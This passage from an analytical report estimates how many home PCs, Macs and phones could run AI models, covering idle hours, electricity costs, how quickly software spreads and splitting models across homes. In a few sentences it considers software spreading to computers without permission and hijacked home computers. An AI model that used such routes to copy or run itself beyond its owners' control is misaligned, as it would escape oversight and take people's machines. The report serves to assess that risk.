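The balance looks closer outside the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 12 million H100-equivalents for all countries other than the United States. If four-fifths of gaming PCs are in those countries, the PCs there provide about 9 million H100-equivalents. In a country with many gamers and few data centres, home computers could have more nominal computing power than the data centres, though the memory limit applies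 there too.

### Misleading totals

In 2026 Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, said that players of the company's game Fortnite have up to 30 gigawatts of computing hardware. Zuhair, in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, accepts the figure but points out that it includes every player's machine, although the players are never all playing at once. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI companies have 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw just over 10 gigawatts, so Fortnite players may seem to own three times as much computing power.

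Gigawatts measure electricity use, not computing power. Fortnite has 110 to 120 million players a month, so if they used 30 gigawatts, each would use about 260 watts, which is plausible for a gaming PC or console in heavy use. Many of these machines are consoles, and some players use phones. If the average machine does 60 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 115 million of them have the computing power of about 3.5 million H100s. The players' machines would then use three times as much electricity as the AI chips counted by Epoch but have less than a quarter of the computing power.

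The gap arises because AI chips do far more arithmetic per watt. Nvidia's B300 uses 1,400 watts and has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, which works out to 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt. The average machine in the Fortnite example manages 0.2 trillion. This comparison favours the B300, since the 260 watts cover a whole computer and the 1,400 only a chip. Epoch AI says that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. If the B300's power use is doubled to account for this, it is still about eight times as efficient.

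The wattage also doesn't show how much memory each machine has. A hundred million machines with 8 gigabytes each have 800 million gigabytes in total, but none of them can hold a 17-gigabyte model on its own.

Some estimates have the opposite flaw and leave out most of the AI chips. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) guesses that the world's computers can do 10²² operations per second in total, and that data centres and other heavily used systems account for 4% of this. He concludes that most of the world's computing power is now in pockets and on desks. In H100-equivalents, his world total is about 5 million and his figure for data centres is 200,000. Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 is four times the first number and a hundred times the second. DeLong is right that home machines do little work most of the time, but his claim about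 where the computing power is was probably true in 2023 and is doubtful now.

### The memory shortage

Home computers need more memory to run better models, and memory has become expensive. Data centres have been buying so much of it since 2025 that manufacturers can't meet the demand from everyone else. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia reportedly told the companies that build its graphics cards that it would charge them more for memory, according to TechRadar. Prices for its newest cards were expected to rise by up to 30% in South Korea, and TechRadar expected the shortage to last into 2027.

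Prices have risen most for the machines that matter most for an overhang. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) notes particular increases for graphics cards with more than 8 gigabytes of memory. Judd reports that Nvidia has apparently cancelled an improved version of its current range and may delay the next one. Older cards and smaller amounts of main memory became more common again in October's Steam results, which HardverFokusz.hu linked to the same pressure. This shift fits the shortage, but it is weak evidence because the survey is so noisy.

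The shortage lowers *f*, the share of machines able to hold a model, below what it would otherwise have been. Owners keep their old cards longer, and those who buy a new one have a reason to choose less memory. As a result, more home computers will become suitable mainly because models shrink rather than because hardware improves. The effect might reverse if companies suddenly bought fewer AI chips, for instance during a pause in training. Manufacturers would then have memory to spare, and cheaper cards with 24 gigabytes could spread to many more homes within a few years.

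## How much of that computing power is idle and usable

The roughly 12 million home computers that can hold a 30-billion-weight model can run it only while they are on and their owners can spare them. The argument's third premise is that they are available most of the time. Home computers are unused for most of the day, but many are off or asleep during those hours, and the best measurements come from offices and volunteers.

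### Off, asleep, idle or lightly used

| State | Typical power of a home desktop | What has to happen before it can run a model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.9 watts | Somebody has to turn it on |
| Asleep | 2.1 watts | The owner, or a program installed earlier, has to wake it |
| On but idle | 52 to 56 watts | A program only needs permission to run |
| On and lightly used | Somewhat more | The model has to leave the owner enough memory and speed |

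The power figures are 2016 estimates by Urban and colleagues, which the California Energy Commission (2021) quotes in a report on desktop computers. A sleeping computer keeps its open programs in memory but, like one that is off, can't run a model. Only the last two states provide computing power without the owner changing their habits.

### What office computers do all day

Some of the evidence comes from night-time inspections of workplaces. *After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment in the USA*, by Webber, Roberson and colleagues, covers offices, schools and medical buildings inspected in three states in the early 2000s. It found that 36% of 1,453 desktops were off, but the share ranged from 5% at one office to 67% at another. Earlier audits had found between 0% and 91% off. The share varies partly because some employers want computers left on overnight for backups, and partly because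 people copy their colleagues.

Software described in a California Energy Commission report recorded the state of more than 400 university staff computers around the clock between March 2017 and May 2018, which gives a fuller picture than a single night inspection. At the start, only 13% of the computers had automatic sleep turned on. The software was meant to persuade people to save energy, so the best guide to ordinary behaviour is the control group, which didn't see its advice. By the end, that group's computers were on but idle 63% of the time, asleep 19% of the time, and either in use or off for the remaining 18%.

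This strongly supports the third premise, but the evidence comes from machines that the consumer version excludes, and it depends heavily on whether automatic sleep is turned on. Computers with automatic sleep turned on spent only 23% of their time idle and 61% asleep in the first weeks of the study. If most home computers go to sleep by themselves, most of their unused hours are unavailable.

Automatic sleep often fails, however. Of 201 computers that had it turned on, 65% showed signs of staying awake when they should have slept. The causes included a wireless mouse and a file-sharing program. A program that runs a model could also keep a computer awake, and many owners might not notice. More than half the people in the study thought their computer went to sleep automatically, and only about a fifth of them were right.

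### What is known about homes

The California Energy Commission also quotes an estimate that the average desktop in an American home uses 246 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 674 watt-hours a day. At 54 watts, the middle of the range for an idle machine, that is enough for

674 / 54 ≈ 12 hours a day.

The true figure is probably lower than 12 hours, because a computer draws more than 54 watts when it is working. The 12 hours also include time when the owner is using the computer. The figure is an average, so it could mean that everybody leaves their computer on for half the day, or that half the people never turn theirs off and the rest never turn theirs on.

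Surveys are a poor way to find out how many computers go to sleep when idle. In one by CalPlug (2014), a Californian research centre that studies appliance energy use, people reported that 88% of home desktops, 96% of laptops and 84% of office desktops went to sleep or shut down automatically. But when researchers checked a sample of office computers, only 30% of the people who had said their machine slept were correct. If people are equally wrong about their computers at home, most home desktops stay awake until somebody turns them off.

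The largest set of measurements that includes home machines comes from volunteers. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, analysed 331,785 computers that were helping SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life, in February 2006. At least 57% of them were in homes. The average computer was on 81% of the time, its owner's settings allowed the project to run for 84% of that, and the project then got 90% of the processor's time. Together these give

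0.81 × 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61,

so a volunteer's computer was usable for about 61% of the day. This is much higher than a typical home computer could offer, because people who join such a project leave their machines on for it. The sample also includes only computers that had finished some work in the previous two weeks.

None of these studies measured graphics card use, which is the most important gap. A card is probably free most of the time its PC is on, since writing and web browsing hardly use it. But people who buy a card with 24 gigabytes of memory tend to have a use in mind, and may spend more hours than the average owner on games, video editing or running models. Without measurements, any figure for how long these cards are idle is a guess.

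### Where the figures for phones come from

*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) states that people typically use their phones for 3 to 6 hours a day and that phones are idle at least 75% of the time. It takes the hours from a page of smartphone statistics on Backlinko, a marketing website. The 75% is what remains of a day after 6 hours of use. The paper cites the same page and two phone studies from 2012 and 2014 for this figure.

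*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025), by the same team, gives a different number, an average of 8 idle hours a day for phones and laptops, again citing Backlinko. Somebody who uses a phone for 3 to 6 hours a day leaves it unused for 18 to 21, so the 8 hours must mean something narrower. The number may refer to overnight charging, since the paper considers only devices that are charging, but the paper doesn't explain. Both numbers are attributed to a secondary source that doesn't clearly support either.

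Charging time is the more useful measure for phones, because running a model drains the battery quickly. *Intelligence per Watt* reports that an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question. A phone battery holds about 14 watt-hours, so the model would empty it in about an hour and a half. Owners might accept that for their own questions but not for other people's. If people charge their phones overnight for 6 to 8 hours, the phones are usable for a quarter to a third of the day, and then only for small models.

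### What running a model costs the owner

A PC with a top gaming card might draw 500 watts while running a model, about as much as a small electric heater on a low setting. Nine hours a day at that rate uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 1,640 kilowatt-hours a year, nearly seven times what the average American home desktop uses now. All of it ends up as heat in the room, which is welcome in winter, but in summer an air conditioner may have to remove it. The fans also make noise, which matters if the computer is in a bedroom and the idle hours are at night.

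Heavy computation also wears out the batteries of laptops and phones. Running on battery power uses up the battery's limited charging cycles, and running while plugged in heats the battery, which also ages it. Xue and colleagues note that phones and similar devices have little cooling, and that heavy computation can make charging less efficient and slow down whatever the owner is doing.

Slow uploads matter much less. Home connections send data 2 to 10 times more slowly than they receive it, and Xue and colleagues put typical upload speeds at 5 to 10 megabytes per second. A million tokens of text takes up about 4 megabytes, so a home computer can upload in one second text that takes its graphics card hours to generate. Upload speed is a problem only if several computers have to work on one model together.

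Interruptions are harder to avoid. *Using Machine Learning to reduce the energy wasted in Volunteer Computing Environments* (2018) used login records from 1,386 computers in 37 groups at a university, where jobs ran on whatever machines were free. The number of free machines varied with the academic year. When somebody sat down at one of them, its job was lost and the electricity it had used was wasted. A language model loses less when interrupted, because its unfinished work is mostly text that the computer can save. Reloading a 17-gigabyte model from a fast disk takes only seconds.

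SETI@home's software stopped by default when someone was using the computer, but 72% of volunteers let it keep running. It needed only about 32 megabytes of memory, though, or about 4% of the 819 megabytes in the average volunteer's computer. A 17-gigabyte AI model fills about 70% of the memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which leaves too little for a demanding game. Owners would have to unload the model whenever they wanted to play one.

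*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), which describes the software that most volunteer projects use, lists uncertain completion times as one of the drawbacks of home computers. Home computers suit work that can wait until morning much better than work for a customer who expects an answer now.

### A million tokens at home and in a data centre

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured the power that an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, drew while running small models. With a model of about 7 billion weights, the card used 2.5 joules per token. At that rate, a million tokens takes 0.69 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs €0.21 at the German price of €0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

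That figure covers only the card. At the measured speed of about 57 tokens per second, the job takes almost five hours, and the rest of the PC, drawing 55 watts, adds about 0.27 kilowatt-hours. Whether to count this depends on whether the PC would have been on anyway. At an American price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the million tokens cost 16 cents if the PC would have been off and 10 cents if it would have been on and idle.

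The table compares the full cost of electricity with the prices *Intelligence per Watt* lists for output from hosted models of similar size in August 2025. The lower three rows use the speeds given earlier for a 27-billion-weight model and assume a power draw of 500 watts for a PC with one RTX 5090 and 1,000 watts for a PC with two. The German price converts to roughly 35 US cents.

| Home set-up | Kilowatt-hours per million tokens | Cost at 17 cents | Cost at 35 cents | Hosted price |
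|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, RTX 4060 Ti | 0.96 | $0.16 | $0.34 | $0.14 |
| 27 billion weights, RTX 5090 | 1.7 | $0.29 | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| The same with a helper model that guesses ahead | 0.9 | $0.15 | $0.31 | $0.45 |
| The same model, two RTX 5090s, eight streams | 0.25 | $0.04 | $0.09 | $0.45 |

For a home computer running one stream, the electricity alone costs between a third and 2.4 times the hosted price, which also covers the chips, the building and any profit. Home computers probably compare less well today, because these hosted prices are more than a year old and prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly. But the owner has already paid for the card, and may value privacy or want a model without a company's restrictions.

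The cost is therefore no great obstacle to running a model at home, but the savings are too small to be much of a reason to do it. Running the 27-billion-weight model in a single stream for nine hours a day would produce about 2.6 million tokens a day. Those tokens would be worth $1.18 at the August 2025 price, and the electricity would cost 77 cents in the United States or $1.58 in Germany. The American user would save 41 cents a day, and few people will put up with a hot and noisy computer for that. An intruder who runs a model on somebody else's machine doesn't pay for the electricity.

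### Why data centres use less energy

Hosted models are cheap largely because each read of the weights serves many people. *Intelligence per Watt* measured this effect on an Nvidia B200 running a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at a time instead of one, the chip drew 3.5 times as much power but did about 40 times as much work, so the energy per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

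Even when handling one request at a time, the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as an Apple M4 Max running the same models. With 64 requests at once, it gave about 28 times as many for the 8-billion-weight model. These figures count only the energy used by the chips. If the data centre uses twice as much power as its chips, the B200 is still about 14 times as efficient in the 64-request case.

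Figures for serving larger models are consistent with this. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) takes 3 to 4 joules per token as typical for models with about 65 billion weights, though this varies widely. The RTX 4060 Ti needed 2.5 joules per token for a model about a ninth of that size.

Xue and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model instead of running one. Training used 2 watt-hours on a MacBook Pro and 9.75 on a phone, compared with 15.3 on an Nvidia A5000. But the A5000 is a workstation card from 2021, and the model had only 125 million weights, probably too few to use the card fully. The result is weak evidence about a modern data centre that serves thousands of people.

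A home computer can also share its reads between jobs, as the last row of the table shows. *Intelligence per Watt* assumes that it can't, which is true when one person asks one question at a time. But someone who sets a model to work overnight on eight separate jobs gets much of the same benefit. Idle hours suit this kind of work, so the efficiency gap during those hours may be smaller than 28-fold.

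Energy per token can also mislead. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) warns that the figure may fall just because a fixed amount of energy is spread over more tokens. Zähl and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 4B used almost the same energy per token with reasoning on (1.94 joules) as with it off (1.87 joules), but four times as much energy per question, because it wrote so much more.

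### How much work could move to home computers

The best local model in *Intelligence per Watt*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71% of the questions, but most home computers cannot run it. It has 120 billion weights and needs a Mac with a lot of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a 12-gigabyte graphics card when compressed to 4 bits, answered 60%, and Qwen3-4B about 50%. Compression reduces the scores further. On one set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% to 49.0% when its weights were compressed from 16 bits to 4, although it used less than a third of the energy.

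The study's headline figure, 88.7%, is higher still. It is the share of questions that at least one of more than 20 local models got right, so achieving it in practice would require knowing beforehand which model to ask. Local models also did much better on chat than on reasoning.

*Intelligence per Watt* simulated sending each question either to a small model on a Mac or to a model with 235 billion weights in a data centre. Compared with sending everything to the large model, this cut energy use by 80% if the choice was always right, and by 64% if it was right four times out of five. The paper acknowledges that the saving comes mainly from using smaller models rather than home hardware. A data centre that ran the same small models in large batches should save even more. The result shows that home computers could handle many simple questions, but not that they would do so more efficiently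 than a data centre.

A later version of the study added 245 longer tasks that required tools. Eighty of these involved typing commands into a computer. On those 80, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. The Mac took 11 times as long per task and used nearly three times the energy. So a home computer that can hold a model succeeds almost as often as a server running the same model, but completes far fewer tasks in the hours it is available.

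### A range for the usable share

The share of hours when a computer is idle and usable depends more on whether its owner leaves it on than on how much they use it. If someone turns on a gaming PC for 5 hours a day and needs the graphics card for half of that time, the card is idle and usable for about 10% of the day. If the PC is on for 12 hours, the most the electricity figures allow for the average American desktop, and the owner needs the card for 3, the share is 38%. SETI@home's volunteers reached 61% because they left their computers on for the project.

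A reasonable range is therefore 10% to 60%, with about 30% as a central guess. The earlier example with invented numbers used one half, which is near the top of this range. If every owner of the 12 million suitable computers took part, an average of 1.2 to 7 million copies would be running at any moment, with 3.6 million as the central figure. The range is rough because it applies habits measured on ordinary desktops to gaming PCs, and because more than half of the 12 million computers are Macs, many of them laptops that sleep as soon as their owners close them.

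The upper part of the range also requires willing owners. Software that spread without permission could use only the hours when computers are already on, perhaps 10% to 40% of the day. It might gain a few more hours by keeping computers awake, but it couldn't turn on a PC that somebody had switched off.

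## How quickly software can reach consumer machines

The argument's fourth premise is that owners of idle computers can quickly get a copy of a model and agree to run it. Copying the file takes minutes or hours. Getting owners to run it takes much longer, and past attempts to recruit home computers have usually reached only a small minority of them.

### Copying the file

Internet companies give speeds in megabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 20-gigabyte model is 160,000 megabits. The median home connection tested worldwide in November 2025 downloaded 106.84 megabits per second, according to figures from the speed-testing company Ookla in ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025). At that speed the file takes

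160,000 / 106.84 ≈ 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes.

| Median home connection | Megabits per second | Time for 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 401 | 7 minutes |
| United States | 316 | 8 minutes |
| United Kingdom | 147 | 18 minutes |
| World | 107 | 25 minutes |

The American figure, from IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, is for early 2026. At Ookla's median speeds for March 2026, the download would take over an hour in Nigeria and nearly 12 hours in Cuba. A 2-gigabyte model for a phone takes about three minutes at the world's median mobile speed.

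A popular release could overload the servers that offer it. If the owners of all 12 million suitable home computers wanted the file on the same day, the servers would have to send 22 million megabits per second. But owners can pass the file to each other. At the median upload speed of 57 megabits per second, sending one copy takes 47 minutes. If every computer with the file kept sending it to computers without it, the number of copies would double every 47 minutes, and one copy would become 12 million in about 18 hours. Sharing would be less efficient in practice, but a shortage of servers would probably delay the spread by days at most.

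### Volunteers for Folding@home

Folding@home is a research project that simulates how proteins move, using software that volunteers have run on their own computers since 2000. Its active devices grew from about 30,000 when it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020 to more than a million within three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021).

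Much of the growth came in the first few days. Folding@home asked for help on March 15, and by March 25 people had installed the software on hundreds of thousands of home PCs. Merritt, in *Virus War Goes Viral*, puts the number as high as 700,000. By March 26 the project had announced a combined speed of more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second (Shilov, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, 2020), and on April 13 it announced 2.4 × 10¹⁸ (Windows Central, *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*, 2020).

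Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the peak as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which at the time was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. About 36,000 H100s would match it in 32-bit arithmetic.

The peak figure is probably too high, because the public total included every machine that had returned any work in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since stopped. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only machines active during a three-day window and assumed that all of them were slow. They estimated 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. On their assumptions, the graphics cards did about 94% of the work. Strait (2020), writing for the university where the project is based, reported over 4 million computers, but that number fits the count of processor cores much better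 than the count of devices.

Only a tiny share of gamers took part. The 280,000 graphics cards equal about 0.2% of Steam's 132 million monthly users, and the true share is lower because technology companies also contributed machines.

Conditions were also unusually good for recruiting volunteers. Zimmerman and colleagues say that many people felt helpless during the pandemic and were glad of something to do. To join, they only had to install one program. The researchers had already divided the simulations into independent pieces, so volunteers could switch off their computers without holding up anyone else. Each piece took a home computer between tens of minutes and a few days.

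After a month, Folding@home's servers had become a bottleneck. About 6 terabytes of results arrived every hour, and the director, Greg Bowman, said staff had to spend time moving data off the servers instead of setting up new simulations (TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020)). People who run an AI model for themselves don't have this problem, but anyone who wanted to use millions of idle home computers to do AI work for others would need to send out the jobs and collect the answers.

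### Paying people to mine Ethereum

From 2015 to 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn money by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their computers tried to guess a large number that was effectively random (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). The computer that guessed correctly added the next list of transactions to Ethereum's records, and its owner got a reward. The calculation depended heavily on memory, so consumer graphics cards did it best. Each guess was independent of the others, so a slow internet connection hardly mattered.

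*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) reports that the Ethereum network was making 874 trillion guesses per second a week before mining ended. The fastest graphics cards make about 100 million per second. If the average card made between 50 and 100 million, about 9 to 17 million cards were mining. That is at least 30 times as many as Folding@home had at its peak.

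But miners bought many of these cards specifically for mining. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* estimates that they spent $15 billion between October 2020 and March 2022. At the average price of $1,056, that would buy about 14 million cards, or nearly a fifth of all desktop cards sold in those 18 months, assuming sales continued at the 2021 rate. Kiffer and colleagues cite a more cautious estimate that miners bought at least 10% of all graphics chips produced.

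Ordinary gaming PCs did little of the mining, according to McDonald's data. In late 2021, he examined about 70,000 computers in Nanopool, a group of miners who shared their rewards. About 31% mined at speeds consistent with having only one graphics card, and they provided 3% of the group's mining power. The fastest computers, which typically had about six cards, provided 74%.

If the whole network had the same mix, single-card computers made 26 trillion guesses per second. At 50 million guesses per second each, that is about 500,000 computers, or 0.4% of the number of Steam users. This estimate is rough because casual miners may have preferred other groups and some gaming PCs have two cards. Even if the true number was five times as high, 98% of gamers were not mining.

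Payment therefore attracted far more computing power than goodwill did, but the growth took years and depended largely on new hardware, so it is a poor example of an overhang.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022, in a planned change called the Merge, and every card that had been mining it lost that income that day. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power moved to other cryptocurrencies at the peak. The move took roughly a day and amounted to at least 358 trillion guesses per second, or about 4 to 7 million cards by the same arithmetic.

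This is the best evidence for the fourth premise. The owners already had their machines running, knew how to install mining software and had a reason to act immediately. People who already run local models are in a similar position when a better one comes out, since they have the software and need only a new file. How quickly future AI software spreads may therefore depend largely on how many people run local models beforehand.

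Most of the cards that moved to other cryptocurrencies didn't keep mining them, because the rewards now had to be shared among far more machines. Pay for the same amount of work settled at about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. Five months later, 12% of Ethereum's old mining power was still mining these other currencies. Some of those miners hoped that prices would rise, some believed in the cause, and others used the heat to warm their homes.

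The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reports an estimate that 20% to 30% of miners shut down altogether. According to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022), some miners had sold their cards before the Merge, which helped halve the price of many models during 2022. Others rented their cards out. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved theirs to AI and other heavy computing, though both reported major losses.

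Any plan to reward owners for running AI could face a similar fall in pay. A cryptocurrency pays out a more or less fixed amount, so every extra card reduces what the others earn. Pay for AI work should fall less, because customers may buy more of it as it gets cheaper. But owners would still compete with each other and with data centres, and the earlier estimate of 41 cents a day for an American owner leaves little room for prices to fall.

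### People who wanted to use the model themselves

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, came closer to a consumer overhang than either of the earlier cases. Stability AI released its weights on August 22, 2022. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and made a picture in a few seconds, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, compared it with OpenAI's DALL-E but noted the crucial difference that Stability AI had released the whole model. Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home.

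About two months later, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model, according to Stability AI. Over the same period, DreamStudio, the company's website for using it, gained well over a million registered users. So at least five times as many people had signed up for the website as had downloaded the model. Even Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, directed readers who wanted to try the model to the website, which was free at the time.

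If we assume that a tenth of Steam users had a card with enough memory, about 13 million gaming PCs could have run the model, and 200,000 developers would equal 1.5% of that number. The number of developers is an imperfect guide to how many home PCs ran it, since some developers probably used office or rented computers, and some people at home may have obtained the model in ways the company didn't count.

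Later download figures are much larger, but they don't show how many owners run a model at home or how often they use it. In August 2026, Stability AI said that its Stable Diffusion models had passed 350 million downloads. That is more than the highest estimate of the number of gaming PCs in the world, so the total must include many repeat downloads and many by servers. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama language models had passed a billion downloads, but the number of home computers that can hold a large model is a small fraction of that.

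AI software installed on a home computer may use a model that runs elsewhere. OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular with programmers in early 2026, runs on the user's computer, where it can open files and operate other programs. It can use a local model, but many people connect it to a hosted one. An agent like this can give a model access to a home computer without running the model on that computer's graphics card.

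### Models that arrive with an update

A program that owners already use can install a model without their having to look for one. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome does this with Gemini Nano, a small language model. The download usually begins when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome briefly tests the graphics chip, then chooses a version with about 4 billion or about 2 billion weights. If the computer is too weak for either, Chrome doesn't download the model.

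Chrome is designed to finish downloading the model without the owner's help. An interrupted download resumes when the connection returns, or when the owner next opens the browser, if that is within 30 days. Chrome also downloads new versions of the model automatically and switches to them while it is running. It deletes the model if the disk gets too full.

In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome had put a 4-gigabyte file on his computer without asking. A reporter found the same file on their own Mac (Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Google replied that Gemini Nano had been available since 2024 and that users had been able to remove it in the browser's settings since February 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026).

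Many users were angry, and some objected to the energy that so many downloads would use. TechRadar's *'The climate costs are insane'* reports that the file came back after people deleted it. Google's documentation says Chrome doesn't automatically download a model again after the browser removes it. Both may be true, since the documentation describes deletions by the browser rather than by users, and a website can trigger a new download at any time.

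TechRadar's headline suggested that the update might affect billions of people, but that is a guess about Chrome's users rather than a count of installations. Hanff found no such file on his second Mac or on a colleague's laptop. Many computers probably have the model, but the number could be far smaller than the number of Chrome users.

Operating systems can deliver models in the same way. Apple sends a model with about 3 billion weights to its newer devices, and in early 2025 began turning on its AI features by default.

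Default installation could largely solve the problem of reaching owners, because the company can test each machine and send it the largest model that fits. But the models delivered so far are small. A 17-gigabyte file would use four times the disk space of the one that caused the complaints, and Chrome's rule about full disks would remove it from more computers. The current models also run only when a program on the device needs them. Owners who objected to a hidden file would probably object more strongly if their computers also spent idle hours on other people's work.

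Criminals install software on home computers without the owners' permission. The US Department of Justice said in 2024 that one network of hijacked home computers had involved more than 19 million internet addresses, although one computer can have several addresses over time.

### How many owners might take part

| Case | Reason to take part | How long it took | Machines | Share of gaming PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
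| Folding@home, 2020 | Helping research | Ten days for much of the growth | 280,000 graphics cards | 0.2% |
| Ethereum, computers with one card | Money | Years | About 500,000 | 0.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, downloaded | Making pictures | Two months | Up to 200,000 | 0.15%, or perhaps 1.5% of those able to run it |

In the successful cases, people knew what they would get in return, whether it was money, pictures or the feeling of helping in an emergency. They could start after installing some software, though the first versions of Stable Diffusion took more effort than Folding@home. The work also came in separate pieces, so each machine was useful by itself. A language model that fits on one graphics card is also useful on a single machine, and programs for running such models have made installation fairly easy. The reward is harder to predict, because it depends on how much better the new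 model is than the one people already use, and on whether a website offers the same thing.

If a new model fits on 12 million home computers, a reasonable estimate is that 0.2% to 10% of their owners would take part in the first few months. The low figure is Folding@home's share. The high figure comes from Ethereum mining, which used 9 to 17 million cards, equal to roughly a tenth of the number of gaming PCs, although miners had bought many of those cards for mining. A central guess is 2%, which is higher than most of the shares in the table because people who own a card with 24 gigabytes of memory are more likely than other gamers to be interested in AI.

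If each computer is available for 30% of the day, the average number of copies running at any moment is

12,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 72,000.

The low end of the range gives about 7,000 copies and the high end 360,000. Default installation could raise the share well above 10%, perhaps to more than half of suitable machines, but only if a large company chose to deliver such a big model and owners let it run while their machines were idle.

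All of these cases offered ordinary owners fairly modest rewards. A model that could do a skilled person's job might be worth many dollars a day to whoever ran it, giving people a much stronger reason to leave their computers on. The 10% figure could then be far too low. But everyone else with a suitable machine would have the same model, and the price of its work would start to fall as soon as they began selling it.

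## Pooling home computers over the internet

The estimate of 72,000 copies covers only computers that can hold a whole model. Home computers working together might also run models too big for any single machine, or even train new ones. Whether this works depends on how much data the machines must send each other, and how often.

| Use | What travels over the internet | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of a model | Requests and answers, as text | About 4 bytes per token |
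| One large model split across machines | Intermediate results, from each machine to the next | About 25,000 bytes per token at each link, for a model like GPT-3 |
| Training, without special methods | A correction to every weight after every batch of text | 2.7 trillion bytes each way per batch, for a model with 671 billion weights |

Separate copies need no pooling, because even a slow home connection can send text much faster than a graphics card writes it.

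### One model in many homes

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. Each volunteer's computer can hold a few neighbouring layers and pass its results to the next computer in a chain. *Parallax* (2025) notes that this usually takes much less network traffic than other ways of dividing a model, because every machine keeps its own weights and cache and sends only intermediate results.

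Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, a 25,000-byte message takes about 3 milliseconds to send, so the delay before each message arrives matters more than the message's size. A token has to pass through the whole chain before the model can start on the next one, so a chain of ten machines adds ten delays to every token.

In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) split BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, across 14 servers in Europe and North America. Some were personal machines and others belonged to university labs, and their graphics cards included the RTX 3060 and RTX 3090. Together they produced 0.83 tokens per second. That was more than four times the best possible speed of a single data-centre chip that had to fetch the weights from main memory, but slower than most people read.

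The model also ran on a chain of 12 simulated machines, where it produced 1.24 tokens per second at connection speeds of both 1,000 and 100 megabits per second. At the slower speed, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut output to 0.57 tokens per second.

Home computers can also disconnect in the middle of an answer, and the part of the cache they held is lost. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes a system in which the user's computer keeps a record of what it sent to each part of the chain, so a replacement machine can rebuild what was lost. In a test with a smaller version of BLOOM where 1% of transfers failed, this system generated 3.38 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for one that started again after every failure.

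Faster cards don't remove the delay. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model with 30 billion weights on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the sites took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% when the machines were in one data centre. The paper's system, BloomBee, processes up to 1.76 times as much text in the same time as earlier systems, partly because each card starts on other requests while its results are in transit.

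Speculative decoding, which speeds up a model on a single home computer, made the split model slower because the helper model's guesses added to the network traffic. Chen and colleagues had to train a small filter that discards unlikely guesses before they are sent. They recommend split models mainly for work that can wait, such as processing a large collection of documents.

GLM 5.2, which takes up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, shows what this would mean for a current model. If each home computer has a 24-gigabyte card and sets aside 2 gigabytes for other software, the model needs 17 of them. Suppose each message takes 25 milliseconds to arrive. The delays then add up to

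17 × 25 = 425 milliseconds per token.

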